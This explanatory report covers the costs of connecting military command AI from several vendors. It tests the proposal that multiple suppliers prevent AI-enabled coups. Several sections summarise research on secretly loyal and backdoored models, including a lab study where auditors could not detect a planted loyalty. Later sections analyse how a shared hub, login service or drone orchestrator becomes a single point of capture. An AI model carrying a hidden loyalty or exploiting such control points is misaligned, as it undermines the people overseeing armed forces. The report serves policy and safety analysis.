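# Interoperability costs of fielding AI systems from several vendors in military command

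## What several AI vendors in military command are meant to prevent

Command and control (C2) is the work of directing armed forces, which includes deciding what units should do, passing down orders and learning the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) quotes the Pentagon's definition, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander over assigned forces" to accomplish a mission. The term also covers the radios, computers and software that commanders use for this work. Private companies now supply artificial intelligence for a good part of it. This creates a political problem as well as a technical one, because whoever controls the software could end up controlling the forces. One proposed safeguard is to buy military AI from several independent developers, so that no single developer could turn a country's weapons against its government.

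But armed forces also have to fight together, so their systems need interoperability, the ability of separately built systems or forces to exchange information and act on it jointly. Products from rival firms seldom have it on delivery, so engineers have to connect them. The connections take money and time to build, reduce performance somewhat, and may remove part of the separation that the government paid for.

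### What AI does in command now

Each US service traditionally built its own tactical network, and the Army's could not interface with the Navy's or the Air Force's. Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to fix this under a concept now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which would link the sensors and weapons of all the services and of allies. Officials compare the network to Uber, which matches riders with drivers by distance and travel time, because it would match each target to the best-placed weapon.

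The Pentagon's main software for this is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. When the user picks one, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or units that could strike it, using constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer questions about the battlefield and help draft courses of action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do all this across eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to another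 by hand.

The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting cell of about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than two thousand staff. This compares an exercise with a war, so it probably overstates the software's benefit. During the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officers are supposed to review every target, but *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that some observers worry approval could become a formality as the time for each decision shrinks.

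AI is also starting to direct weapons. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an orchestrator, meaning software that assigns tasks to other AI systems, sensors or weapons. DIU (2026) asked for a product that works with any vehicle and coordinates whole fleets, and Defense One (2026) described the groups it would direct as different drones from different makers. Nearly every drone now needs its own trained operator. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) explains that an orchestrator could let one ordinary service member direct a whole group in plain English, with orders like "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". In a small Pentagon experiment that same month, one person designated the targets and left the details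 to the software, and one lead drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks almost simultaneously.

### The 2025 proposal

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argued for using several vendors to guard against a seizure of power. They note that a coup today needs soldiers, and that mature democracies rarely suffer one because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Weapons that need no soldiers would remove that obstacle. A plotter would not need to control the whole force, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could keep other units from stepping in.

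The report by Davidson and colleagues concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that controls fully autonomous weapons. It describes four ways to take power with such AI. The weapons might be designed to obey one leader, a developer might plant a hidden loyalty in them, an intruder might hack them, or someone might secretly build a private robot force. The report proposes a different rule for each, and its rule against hidden loyalties is to buy from several providers.

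Under the report's rule of "balance of production", there should be enough providers of autonomous military systems that if any one of them had subverted its products, those products would not suffice for a coup. The idea resembles counterbalancing, the long-standing practice of dividing armed power among separate forces so that no single one can seize the state unopposed. But the report warns that several manufacturers are no protection if they all use AI from one developer, because that developer might subvert everything they make. So several developers must also supply the AI that designs the weapons and the AI that pilots them.

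If four firms each build a quarter of a country's combat drones and three of them use the same developer's model, the procurement office counts four vendors, but one developer supplies the model for three quarters of the fleet. The rule also depends on how large a share is enough for a coup, which nobody knows. If a few battalions' worth is enough, a quarter of the fleet may already be too much, unless the other three quarters can and will oppose it.

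In the same report, Davidson and colleagues propose a separate rule that no one person should control too many fully autonomous weapons. They sketch two designs. In one, junior officers each command a small group of weapons, so a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. In the other, a large group of weapons acts together but accepts an order only after several people have approved it, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. They also want remote off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgement. They present these proposals as preliminary, with "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work, and support them only with argument because no such force exists to test them on.

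### Two threats and four separations

These rules are meant to prevent two threats. The first is that a builder hides a loyalty in its product. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its users, operators or auditors. The crude form is a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a specific trigger. In the sophisticated form, the model looks for chances to help that actor in any situation.

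Researchers have already produced narrow versions in the laboratory. In a 2026 experiment that the agenda describes, Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to favour a chosen party under specific conditions, and auditors who could only question the models could not tell them from clean ones. *AI Integrity* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency for the sophisticated form, though they might gain both soon. For weapons the crude form could be bad enough, because a drone could change sides on a coded signal without either ability.

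The second threat is a leader at the top of the chain of command who controls all the lawfully supplied AI systems and uses them to seize or keep power. Every product passes its audit, works as specified with nothing hidden, and obeys orders from that chain.

The two can also merge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that a model could be secretly loyal to an official. Executive agencies have every reason to search a model for loyalty to its developer or to a foreign state, but not for loyalty to the executive itself. AI companies also depend on the executive for contracts, chip export licences and antitrust decisions. Several vendors would help less in this case, because one customer can pressure all of them, although each extra firm is one more that might refuse or disclose what it was asked to do.

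A separation is any arrangement that keeps control of one system from giving control of another. Four kinds matter here, and they do different jobs. (Credentials are the passwords and cryptographic keys by which a system checks who is giving it an order.)

| What differs between systems | Against a builder's hidden loyalty | Against a leader who commands everything |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Strong, if the AI models differ too and no one's share is enough for a coup | None: every product obeys the same lawful orders |
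| Commander | Weak: a disloyal weapon ignores its officer | Strong, if the weapons will not move without those officers |
| Credentials | Stops one firm's product from giving orders to another's | Gives the division of command technical force, until the leader can demand all the keys |
| Network | Cuts the route from a subverted system to the rest | Slight: the leader can send the same order down each network |

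The first two rows match rules to threats as the report does. The last two are an inference from how such systems work, and they apply most directly to the hacker, who needs a route into each system and a key that it accepts. The hacking threat also depends on who builds the systems. Davidson and colleagues note that if one developer's AI designed most of a country's weapons, the weapons might share software and therefore flaws, so finding a few flaws would give a hacker access to most of them.

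A country could follow a rule requiring several AI vendors and be no safer from its own head of government. Dividing command among many officers would not necessarily protect it from a vendor either, since a single supplier could still take control of the whole command.

### A target report on its way through the system

A command system can have several vendors at any of its layers. The US Army's new system, Next Generation Command and Control, has four layers. *NGC2* (Smith, 2026) defines the transport layer as the networks that move data, the infrastructure layer as the hardware that hosts the software, the data layer as the part that cleans, tags and synchronises information for every program, and the application layer as the programs that soldiers use. The model, which applications call on for analysis, and the orchestrator also matter for AI.

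In an invented example, a reconnaissance drone films a rocket launcher, and a vision model on board labels it. A radio link (the transport layer) carries the label and a still image to a command post, where servers (the infrastructure layer) receive them along with every other feed. The data layer turns the report into a standard record of what the object is, where and when it was seen, and the model's confidence. An artillery application reads the record, draws a symbol on the map and lists the units in range. It then prompts a language model, which drafts two options, and an officer chooses one. The orchestrator splits the decision into tasks, with two drones to attack and one to watch, and the transport layer carries the orders to them. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the Army's system in a large exercise in July 2026, put its processing time at under four minutes per target,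 according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says*.

A different company could supply each step, and the Pentagon is moving that way. In May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton lists SpaceX for connectivity, OpenAI and Google for frontier models, Nvidia for chips, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud arm for large-scale deployment. She calls this line-up a safeguard against any one company becoming indispensable.

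Dividing the work among several vendors balances production only up to a point. If one firm supplies all the radios and another all the data software, neither has a rival at its own layer, and a hidden loyalty in the data software could affect every target report in the army. Balance, as Davidson and colleagues use the term, requires at least two independent suppliers doing the same job, each serving a different part of the force.

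### Why the mission pulls the other way

Layton concedes that with several vendors "integration becomes harder, and coordination more complex". The U.S. Army has already run into this problem. Two industry teams were building versions of its new system, one under Anduril for the 4th Infantry Division and one under Lockheed Martin for the 25th, an arrangement close to a balance of production. In June 2026 the Army put both divisions on a common data layer, with Anduril in the lead and Palantir as its partner, because it wanted a baseline it could scale quickly. Lockheed Martin kept its role in fitting out the 25th.

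The Pentagon is centralizing control of drones as well. A June 2026 memo put one official in charge of most of its drones and of its autonomy and swarming software, with instructions to enforce joint technical standards and interoperability, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*. The Pentagon also wants a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December 2026 that support in Congress was doubtful.

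A single four-star commander does not necessarily break the rule on commanders. A general who can move weapons only through colonels and captains fits the first of the two designs in the 2025 report. The orchestrator is harder to reconcile with the rule, because it is promoted as a way for one person to direct many machines without those officers.

How separate connected systems remain depends largely on what the connection carries. If two systems exchange target reports but each takes orders only from its own officers, most of the separation survives. An orchestrator, however, gives orders to other firms' systems, so it needs credentials that all of them accept.

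## How integration costs grow with the number of systems: a calculation

The cost of connecting systems depends first on the number of links between them. Suppose an army owns n command systems from different vendors, and each must exchange information with all the others. Each system then needs n − 1 links. Multiplying by n counts every link twice, once from each end, so connecting the systems directly takes n(n − 1)/2 links.

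The alternative is a hub, meaning either a published message standard or a shared data layer such as the Army's. Each system needs one adapter to translate between its own format and the common one, so n systems need n adapters.

Connecting eight systems takes 28 links if each pair is joined directly, or 8 adapters if every system connects through a shared hub. When a ninth system joins, engineers must build eight new links or one new adapter. A hundred systems would need 4,950 links. Tim Grayson, then a director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Breaking Defense that integration programs take so long and cost so much because engineers have to "hand-code each of those n-square translations and test them". The hub has no advantage with two or three systems, since two need one link or two adapters, and three need three of either.

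### Updates

Vendors keep changing their software after delivery, and any change can break a connection. Suppose each of the eight systems changes once a month, for a total of 96 changes a year. If the systems are connected directly, each change requires retesting seven links, or 672 link tests a year. With a hub, each change requires retesting one adapter, or 96 tests a year, but a change to the hub itself requires retesting all eight adapters.

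| Systems | Direct links | Adapters | Link tests a year | Adapter tests a year, hub unchanged | Adapter tests a year, hub changing monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 144 | 48 | 96 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 672 | 96 | 192 |
| 16 | 120 | 16 | 2,880 | 192 | 384 |

With eight systems, the hub would have to change 72 times a year, more than once a week, to need as many tests as direct links do.

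In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered that the latest AI models reach its users within 30 days of public release. Its approval process is much slower. Software needs a security approval, called an authority to operate, before it may run on a military network. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Courtney (2026) put the usual wait for this approval at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. If that wait limits each system to between two and four updates a year, direct connection needs 112 to 224 tests a year and an unchanging hub needs 16 to 32, a ratio of seven to one that stays the same at any update rate.

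GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, gives an idea of how long a single connection takes. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that other models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By then, ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The models in the portal do not have to exchange anything with each other, so this wait is roughly the delay for one adapter per vendor.

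### Where the assumptions fail

Usually, not every system needs to exchange data with every other. *STITCHES* (2016), a set of slides by Evan Fortunato, an engineer who worked on integration tools for DARPA, gives a more realistic example: a surveillance network with a wide-area camera, a tracker, a display, a program that steers the sensors, and any number of narrow-view sensors. With four narrow-view sensors, the network has eight systems and 17 one-way connections, out of a possible 56. Each additional narrow-view sensor adds three connections, so the total grows linearly.

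Splitting the eight systems into two groups of four, fully connecting each group and joining the groups with one link reduces the total from 28 links to 13. If each group has its own hub instead, with one link between the hubs, the total is nine, compared with eight for a single hub. The number of links is therefore almost no reason to prefer one hub to two. The extra cost of a second hub comes from buying it, hosting it, getting it approved and keeping the two sets of definitions consistent. But a single hub also gives whoever runs it leverage over all eight systems, which is the subject of the next section.

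The calculation also treats a link and an adapter as equal amounts of work. An adapter can be harder because it relies on a common standard that has to suit everybody, and Fortunato describes the effort of agreeing on one as enormous. Vendors then depart from the standard. Jimmy Jones, a DARPA program manager, observed that engineers often have to write translations by hand even between two versions of the same standard (*Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain*, 2019, a conference abstract). Direct links are also harder to maintain than the calculation suggests. According to *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (2026), a paper on factory software, each direct link between two systems contains unstated assumptions about both that are difficult to audit or reuse.

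Finally, the vendors might coordinate their releases. If all eight updated their systems on the same day each month, one round of 28 tests would cover every update, and the yearly total for direct links would halve to 336. But rival firms have little reason to keep a shared release calendar unless the buyer enforces it.

### Exchanging messages and sharing meaning

A connection can pass every test of format and still deliver wrong information. Engineers have several scales for this, including one called LISI and one from NATO. Wang, Tolk and Wang (2009), in *The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model*, set out a scale that pays more attention to meaning. It runs from level 0, no connection, to level 6:

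- Level 1 (technical): the systems can exchange data.
- Level 2 (syntactic): they use the same format, but "the meaning of data elements is not established".
- Level 3 (semantic): they agree on what the terms mean.
- Level 4 (pragmatic): they also know the context in which the other side uses the data.
- Level 5 (dynamic): they can follow changes of meaning while they run.
- Level 6 (conceptual): they share the assumptions behind each other's models.

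An example from industry shows why the upper levels matter. *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2026) describes a supplier that publishes a field called "capacity", in units per eight-hour shift. The customer's planning software works in units per hour, so an engineer writes a rule that divides the figure by eight. Months later the supplier redefines capacity as units per hour. Every message still arrives and every number looks plausible, but the customer's plan now understates capacity by a factor of eight. A field for "rounds available" would fail in the same way if one vendor's software switched from counting per battery to counting per gun.

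A manager inside one company can order two teams to change a definition together, but nobody has that authority over two independent vendors. A defence ministry is in a better position than the vendors to deal with this, because it can require notice of such changes in both contracts. Without notice, a change would not trigger any of the 672 tests.

Sekar and Nezamoddini looked for published systems that could detect and repair a broken translation between separately owned systems while running. All 32 studies that met their criteria set the translation in advance, and none repaired it. The review covers software models of factories, cities and the like, mostly prototypes, and its two screeners agreed only slightly more often than chance, so it may have missed some work. Still, finding none in 32 studies suggests that level 5 is rare.

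Level 3 usually means agreeing on one reference model, which then serves as a hub for meaning. Command and control has had a candidate for years, a data model called C2IEDM. *Implementation of Formal Standard for Interoperability in M&S/System of Systems Integration* (2024) reports that one evaluation found it met almost all the basic needs, while another found it too large to be practical.

### STITCHES

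DARPA tried to keep the number of interfaces as low as a hub would, without requiring general agreement on a common standard. Its tool, STITCHES (System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems), writes software that translates between the formats systems already use. According to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), it "does not force a common interface standard".

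Engineers for each system enter its message fields, such as time or position, as points in the tool's graph. Where the engineers of two systems understand each other's fields, they write a rule that converts one field into the other, and the rule becomes a line between the two points. To connect any two systems, the tool searches for a path between their messages, combines the rules along it and compiles the result into code.

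Fortunato illustrates this with clocks. A tracker's time is the sensor's time minus 17, and a display's time is the sensor's time minus 36. No rule links the tracker directly to the display, so the software adds 17 to the tracker's time to get the sensor's time, then subtracts 36 to get the display's. Two agreements between engineers therefore give three working connections. In the same way, eight systems joined in a chain need seven agreements, while connecting every pair directly would need 28.

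Fortunato estimated that preparing each new version of a system takes days of work and that setting up a new combination of prepared systems takes hours. The translation is fast. In his tests, a message took 0.7 to 1.1 milliseconds with no translation and 1.2 to 2.0 milliseconds when every field changed, but both ends ran on one workstation with the security checks switched off. In a 2020 Air Force demonstration, STITCHES carried the machine-to-machine messages used to scramble fighters to intercept cruise missiles.

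Preston Dunlap, then the Air Force's chief architect, compared translating between systems' formats to Google Translate, according to Defense Daily, except that each translation is needed only once. But a translation has to be updated when one of the systems changes. If the "days" quoted for an update means three, 96 updates a year take 288 working days, more than one engineer's full-time job. A mistaken rule would also corrupt the data on every path that uses it, and a path can carry only information that every format along it can hold. In another of Fortunato's examples, an upgraded radar can replace the old one anywhere, but only by dropping the more detailed target signature it was upgraded to provide.

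An organization also has to take responsibility for the tool. FedScoop's *DARPA program that could enable JADC2 at risk* described STITCHES as in danger of being dropped between research and long-term support. According to AFCEA's *Wing Advances Key Machine-to-Machine Communications Tool*, the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing was the first unit to put STITCHES into service and had to build its own integration team, starting with five trained people.

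### What AI adds

The calculation so far applies to ordinary software, which normally gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can check each case once. A language model may answer the same question differently each time. To be 95 per cent confident that a connection fails less than once in a hundred tries, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure. At that standard, the 672 yearly link tests become about 200,000 runs, and the hub's 96 tests become about 29,000. Computers can carry out the runs, but people have to decide what counts as a failure, which is hard when the output is a paragraph of advice to a commander.

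Applications also send each model a prompt, a set of written instructions that engineers tune until that model performs well, but the same prompt may not suit another vendor's model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers took prompts tuned for one model on chess puzzles and gave them to others. Of 49 such transfers, 31 improved the second model's results, 16 made them worse and two changed nothing. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts mostly had no effect or did harm on a test of logical inference, changing accuracy by an average of −1.4 per cent. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, though one failed on every model except its own. An army that changed models could probably keep many of its prompts, but it would have to test them all because it could not know beforehand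 which ones would fail.

Confidence scores cause a less obvious problem. In the invented rocket launcher example, the drone's report included the model's confidence that it had labelled the object correctly. If two vendors' drones both report 90 per cent, an officer will treat the reports as equally reliable, though they may not be. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models from three companies on 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model state how sure it was of its answers. It graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25 per cent scores 0.1875. The models ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five scored worse than random guessing. These results do not carry over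 to drones, because the models were chatbots answering quiz questions and image-recognition software produces its scores differently. But a rule such as "alert the commander above 80 per cent" would need separate calibration for each vendor's model, and again after each update.

One way to make confidence comparable across systems is to have a single model grade all their answers, as *RACER* (2026) does when routing questions among several language models. This adds another shared component, and every vendor's reports then depend on its grades.

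The software industry has developed agent protocols to connect AI products. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, often using other software as tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, standardises how a model finds and uses tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from Google, lets agents publish "cards" that list their skills, so that other agents can find them and hand them tasks. Both replace many private connections with one shared format, so each system needs only one interface, as it would with a hub.

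The protocols do much less to ensure that agents interpret messages the same way. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 such protocols and found good support for delivering and structuring messages but little for clarifying or checking them. Two agents can exchange the correctly formatted instruction "Book a flight to Springfield" without the protocol requiring either to ask which Springfield. Developers have to handle that in prompts and in custom code around each model, which the paper describes as a hidden maintenance cost. This is roughly level 2 on the scale of levels. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the same problem in an older agent language, FIPA-ACL, whose messages could name the vocabulary they used but which had no way to reconcile two different vocabularies. A2A also lacks rules of authority. Version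 1.0.1, from May 2026, allows extensions, but none of the four official examples deals with governance, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). Armed forces would have to add their own rules about which agents may give tasks to which others.

Testing single connections may also miss faults that appear only when particular models work together. If eight jobs in a command system can each go to either of two approved models, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations. Testing every pair of models on every direct link takes 28 × 4 = 112 tests, and testing each model on its own adapter takes 16, but neither would catch a fault that needs three particular models at once. (A later section covers laboratory measurements of mixed teams.)

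Certification multiplies these numbers again. Courtney notes that when one US service certifies a model, the others give its evidence no formal weight, so each starts over. The services also label their data differently, and testers may have to reformat it before testing. Army approval for the office network does not cover devices in the field. If three services each repeated the 96 adapter tests, the total would be 288.

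### One-time, recurring and operational costs

The one-time costs are building the links or adapters, agreeing on a standard and getting the first approvals. *Unified Message Model for Heterogeneous Serial Data Exchange Protocols* (2026) describes interface development as among the most labour-intensive parts of integration, mostly because engineers copy the same information from one form to another by hand and make mistakes. Tools like STITCHES cut this kind of work the most.

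Recurring costs arise with every update and include retests, recertification, prompt tuning, and the salaries of people who understand the connections. With monthly updates, they soon exceed the one-time costs. If eight systems are directly connected, each link needs 24 tests a year, one for each monthly update to either of its two systems. If a test takes a twentieth of the effort of building the link, a year of testing takes more effort than building it.

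Integrating systems burdens the people who use them with delay, training and extra work. Translation software adds two milliseconds, which is negligible in the four minutes that one Army division reported for processing a target. A missing connection causes a much longer delay. *Stove-Piped Systems Will Strangle Advanced AI in the Cradle* (Krokowski, 2025) describes an imaginary base under attack by a drone swarm, where one AI system has spotted the swarm, another has predicted its tactics, and operators have to combine the two by hand. Krokowski works for Booz Allen Hamilton, which develops software of this kind, but the point is sound. If an operator needs 30 seconds to retype a target report, a four-minute process takes an eighth longer for every target. A ministry that saves money on retests may therefore cause such delays, because operators may have to bypass a link that nobody has retested.

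The amount of training depends on how the vendors' products are distributed across the force. If every headquarters uses all eight products, every staff officer has to learn eight, but most people learn only one if each vendor equips a different part of the force, as under the balance of production. In that case, the extra training falls on soldiers who transfer between units and on the staff of the headquarters above them, who have to read reports from several systems at once.

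## How connecting separate systems can create a single point of control

Connecting eight command systems through a hub takes 20 fewer links than connecting every pair, but it places whoever controls the hub between all eight. That person might be a vendor's engineer with maintenance access, a military administrator, an intruder with a stolen password, or an official whom the administrators obey. The table lists what that person could do at each of five layers that several vendors' systems might share, assuming no other safeguard prevented it.

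### What each shared layer gives to whoever runs it

| Shared layer | See | Withhold | Falsify | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and data | Reports from every force | Single reports or whole units | Positions, times, identities | Nothing directly |
| Definitions | How the software sorts each report | Warnings, by setting a threshold too high | The label on a real object | Nothing directly, but a label can trigger a rule for firing |
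| Login and permissions | Who uses what, and when | Any user's access | A user's identity | Whatever that user could order |
| Model hosting | Questions and answers | A model, or one unit's access to it | Answers, by swapping the model or its instructions | Only what applications carry out without a human |
| Orchestrator | Every task and its result | Tasks, so that a fleet stays idle | Reports of what the fleets did | Every fleet that accepts its commands |

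The US Army's common data layer is already producing a shared map. Anduril's Lattice software is to be the backbone for both test divisions, and Lockheed Martin now helps to install it, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). The divisions can still use different applications, but both will draw their maps from data passed through the same software. An error or planted false data there could reach both divisions, and neither could use the other's map to check its own. The danger does not depend on Anduril's intentions, since an intruder with the same access could also plant false data.

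A data layer also contains definitions, such as what makes a unit "ready" or an aircraft "hostile". Engineers call a structured set of these an ontology. Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, argues that vendors own the ontology in American command platforms and can change it without notice, while most senior leaders assume that it follows published doctrine. In his hypothetical example, engineers have tuned a warning threshold to one adversary. An experienced analyst recognises a different adversary's force movements as preparation for an attack, but the software gives no warning. Because the definitions are proprietary, she cannot show her commander where the software's assessment differs from hers. Kamien discloses that he runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients.

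Changing how a weapon system classifies targets can have almost the same effect as ordering it to fire. On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado that gave no identification signal met them. The rules let the crew fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. Nobody had tampered with the criteria, but a saboteur who wanted the battery to fire on friendly aircraft could have got the same result by loosening them, without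 sending any orders.

Shared logins are even more dangerous, because someone who controls them can pose as any officer. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the Next Generation Command and Control prototype, warned in an internal memo that any authorised user could reach all its applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that no log recorded what they did. One outside company's application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) also reported the replies. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of problems it had since dealt with, Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, and the Army's chief information officer said that the memo had helped to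 sort and reduce the risks. The flaws may well be gone. But a platform that runs many vendors' programs relies on its permissions to keep them apart, and this prototype's permissions did not yet do so.

A company that hosts other firms' models can read what users ask, cut a model off or replace it with an altered copy. To detect a replacement, Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, storing it in several safe places and regularly checking the hosted model against it. This offers little protection if the host does the checking.

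Choosing which model answers which question is another source of power. In *Rethinking the Role of a Systems Integrator for Artificial Intelligence*, Rebesco and Manganiello (2024) propose a permanent market in which models from many vendors compete for each piece of data, such as an image that needs a label, and a matching engine picks the winner. Both are executives of Striveworks, a machine-learning company that sells to the Pentagon. They want vendors to keep improving after winning a contract, and the plan might achieve that. But a single engine would assign work to all the vendors, and someone in control of it could send every image of a particular airfield to a model that is bad at recognising aircraft. Rebesco and Manganiello want the matching algorithm to be public, which would make this easier to notice.

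Of the five layers, only the orchestrator exists to issue commands. The Pentagon announced progress on its orchestrator program in November 2026 and will publish the results of its prize challenge when it ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). DIU expects to make several awards. If three products can each command every fleet, an intruder has three places from which to take over all of them. Several orchestrators are safer than one only if each fleet accepts orders from a single product, which is the incompatibility the program is supposed to end.

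### Three fleets from three vendors

Reliability engineers count weak points like these using minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of components whose combined failure, or in this case capture, is enough to defeat the whole arrangement. A plotter relying on that set would need to capture every component in it.

Suppose that vendors A, B and C each supply an equal fleet of armed drones, and that any two fleets can defeat the third and seize the state. If the fleets share nothing, the minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, so a plotter has to capture two fleets. If all three fleets accept orders from an orchestrator, O, then {O} is also a minimal cut set, and a plotter can seize the state by capturing the orchestrator alone.

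If each of the three fleets has an independent 10 per cent chance of capture, the chance that a plotter gets at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. Adding an orchestrator with its own 10 per cent chance of capture raises this to 12.5 per cent. The 10 per cent is invented, and real captures might well be linked, because a plotter who has subverted one firm probably knows how to subvert another. But for any small chance p, adding the orchestrator raises the risk from about 3p² to more than p.

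Connecting the fleets differently avoids this. All three share a read-only picture of the battlefield, which officers cannot use to send commands, and each fleet obeys only orders signed with its own commander's cryptographic key. {O} is then no longer a minimal cut set, and seizing the state again takes two fleets. Each fleet's builder, who might have hidden something in the drones, could seize it, and so could whoever holds its key. Each pair of fleets therefore gives 2 × 2 = 4 minimal cut sets, and the three pairs give 12, all with two members.

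A plotter who takes control of the shared picture can still deceive all three fleets. He could show their commanders a fake foreign attack on the capital and get them to sign the orders he wants. This is harder than giving the orders himself, because two officers have to believe the lie, and phone calls, television or the fleets' own sensors could expose it. The deception might last for the first half hour of a crisis.

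The details of a contract can again make one capture enough to take control. If vendor A also builds the orchestrator, whoever subverts A controls all three fleets. One capture is also enough if two of the fleets run on one developer's model, or if one login service issues all the commanders' keys. The remote off-switches that Davidson and colleagues recommend also need care. If one office can switch off all three fleets, a plotter who holds that office and one fleet can ground the other two and win with a third of the force. That takes two captures, unless the person with the switch also commands a fleet.

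### Whether connection wears separation away

An armed force could choose the read-only picture and separate keys and stay with them. The argument that it will not is roughly that a hub is the cheapest way to connect systems, so the force builds one. Some units keep exceptions at first, such as data they do not share or orders they do not accept, but commanders remove these in a crisis because they take time. The hub's owner keeps the definitions, so systems that look separate all depend on one company's view of the battlefield. Control therefore moves to one place even though the number of vendors stays the same.

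The cost argument for a hub is weaker than it sounds, because three fleets need three links with or without one. The Army wanted a common data layer as a baseline that it could scale quickly, which is a real saving and probably a bigger one. But a hub can also be a published standard that each vendor implements for itself, and an attacker who broke into the publisher's office would not gain control of the systems that use it. Cost therefore pushes armed forces towards one format, but towards one operator only when they buy the format as part of a product, as the Army did.

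There is better evidence that exceptions disappear under pressure, and the Pentagon began restricting them without a crisis. In its January 2026 memo, the Department of War gave officials seven days to justify refusing a data request from the chief digital and AI office. The memo also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any non-statutory requirement, and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth calling data hoarding "a national security risk". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, objects that the memo turned oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

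People who defend the exceptions may also find it harder to speak up. *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (Washington Technology, 2025) reports that after Chiulli's warning reached the press, Army under secretary Mike Obadal said that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that staff should raise such concerns in conversation. He wanted faster fixes and less bureaucracy, but conversations leave no written record for auditors.

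All this concerns data and approvals, though, and the January memo does not address who may give orders to weapons. The board also cannot waive statutes, so it could not remove a separation that Congress had written into law, though it might remove one that rested on a policy document. Current law only partly constrains the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing authority and need only notify Congress within 60 days, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation.

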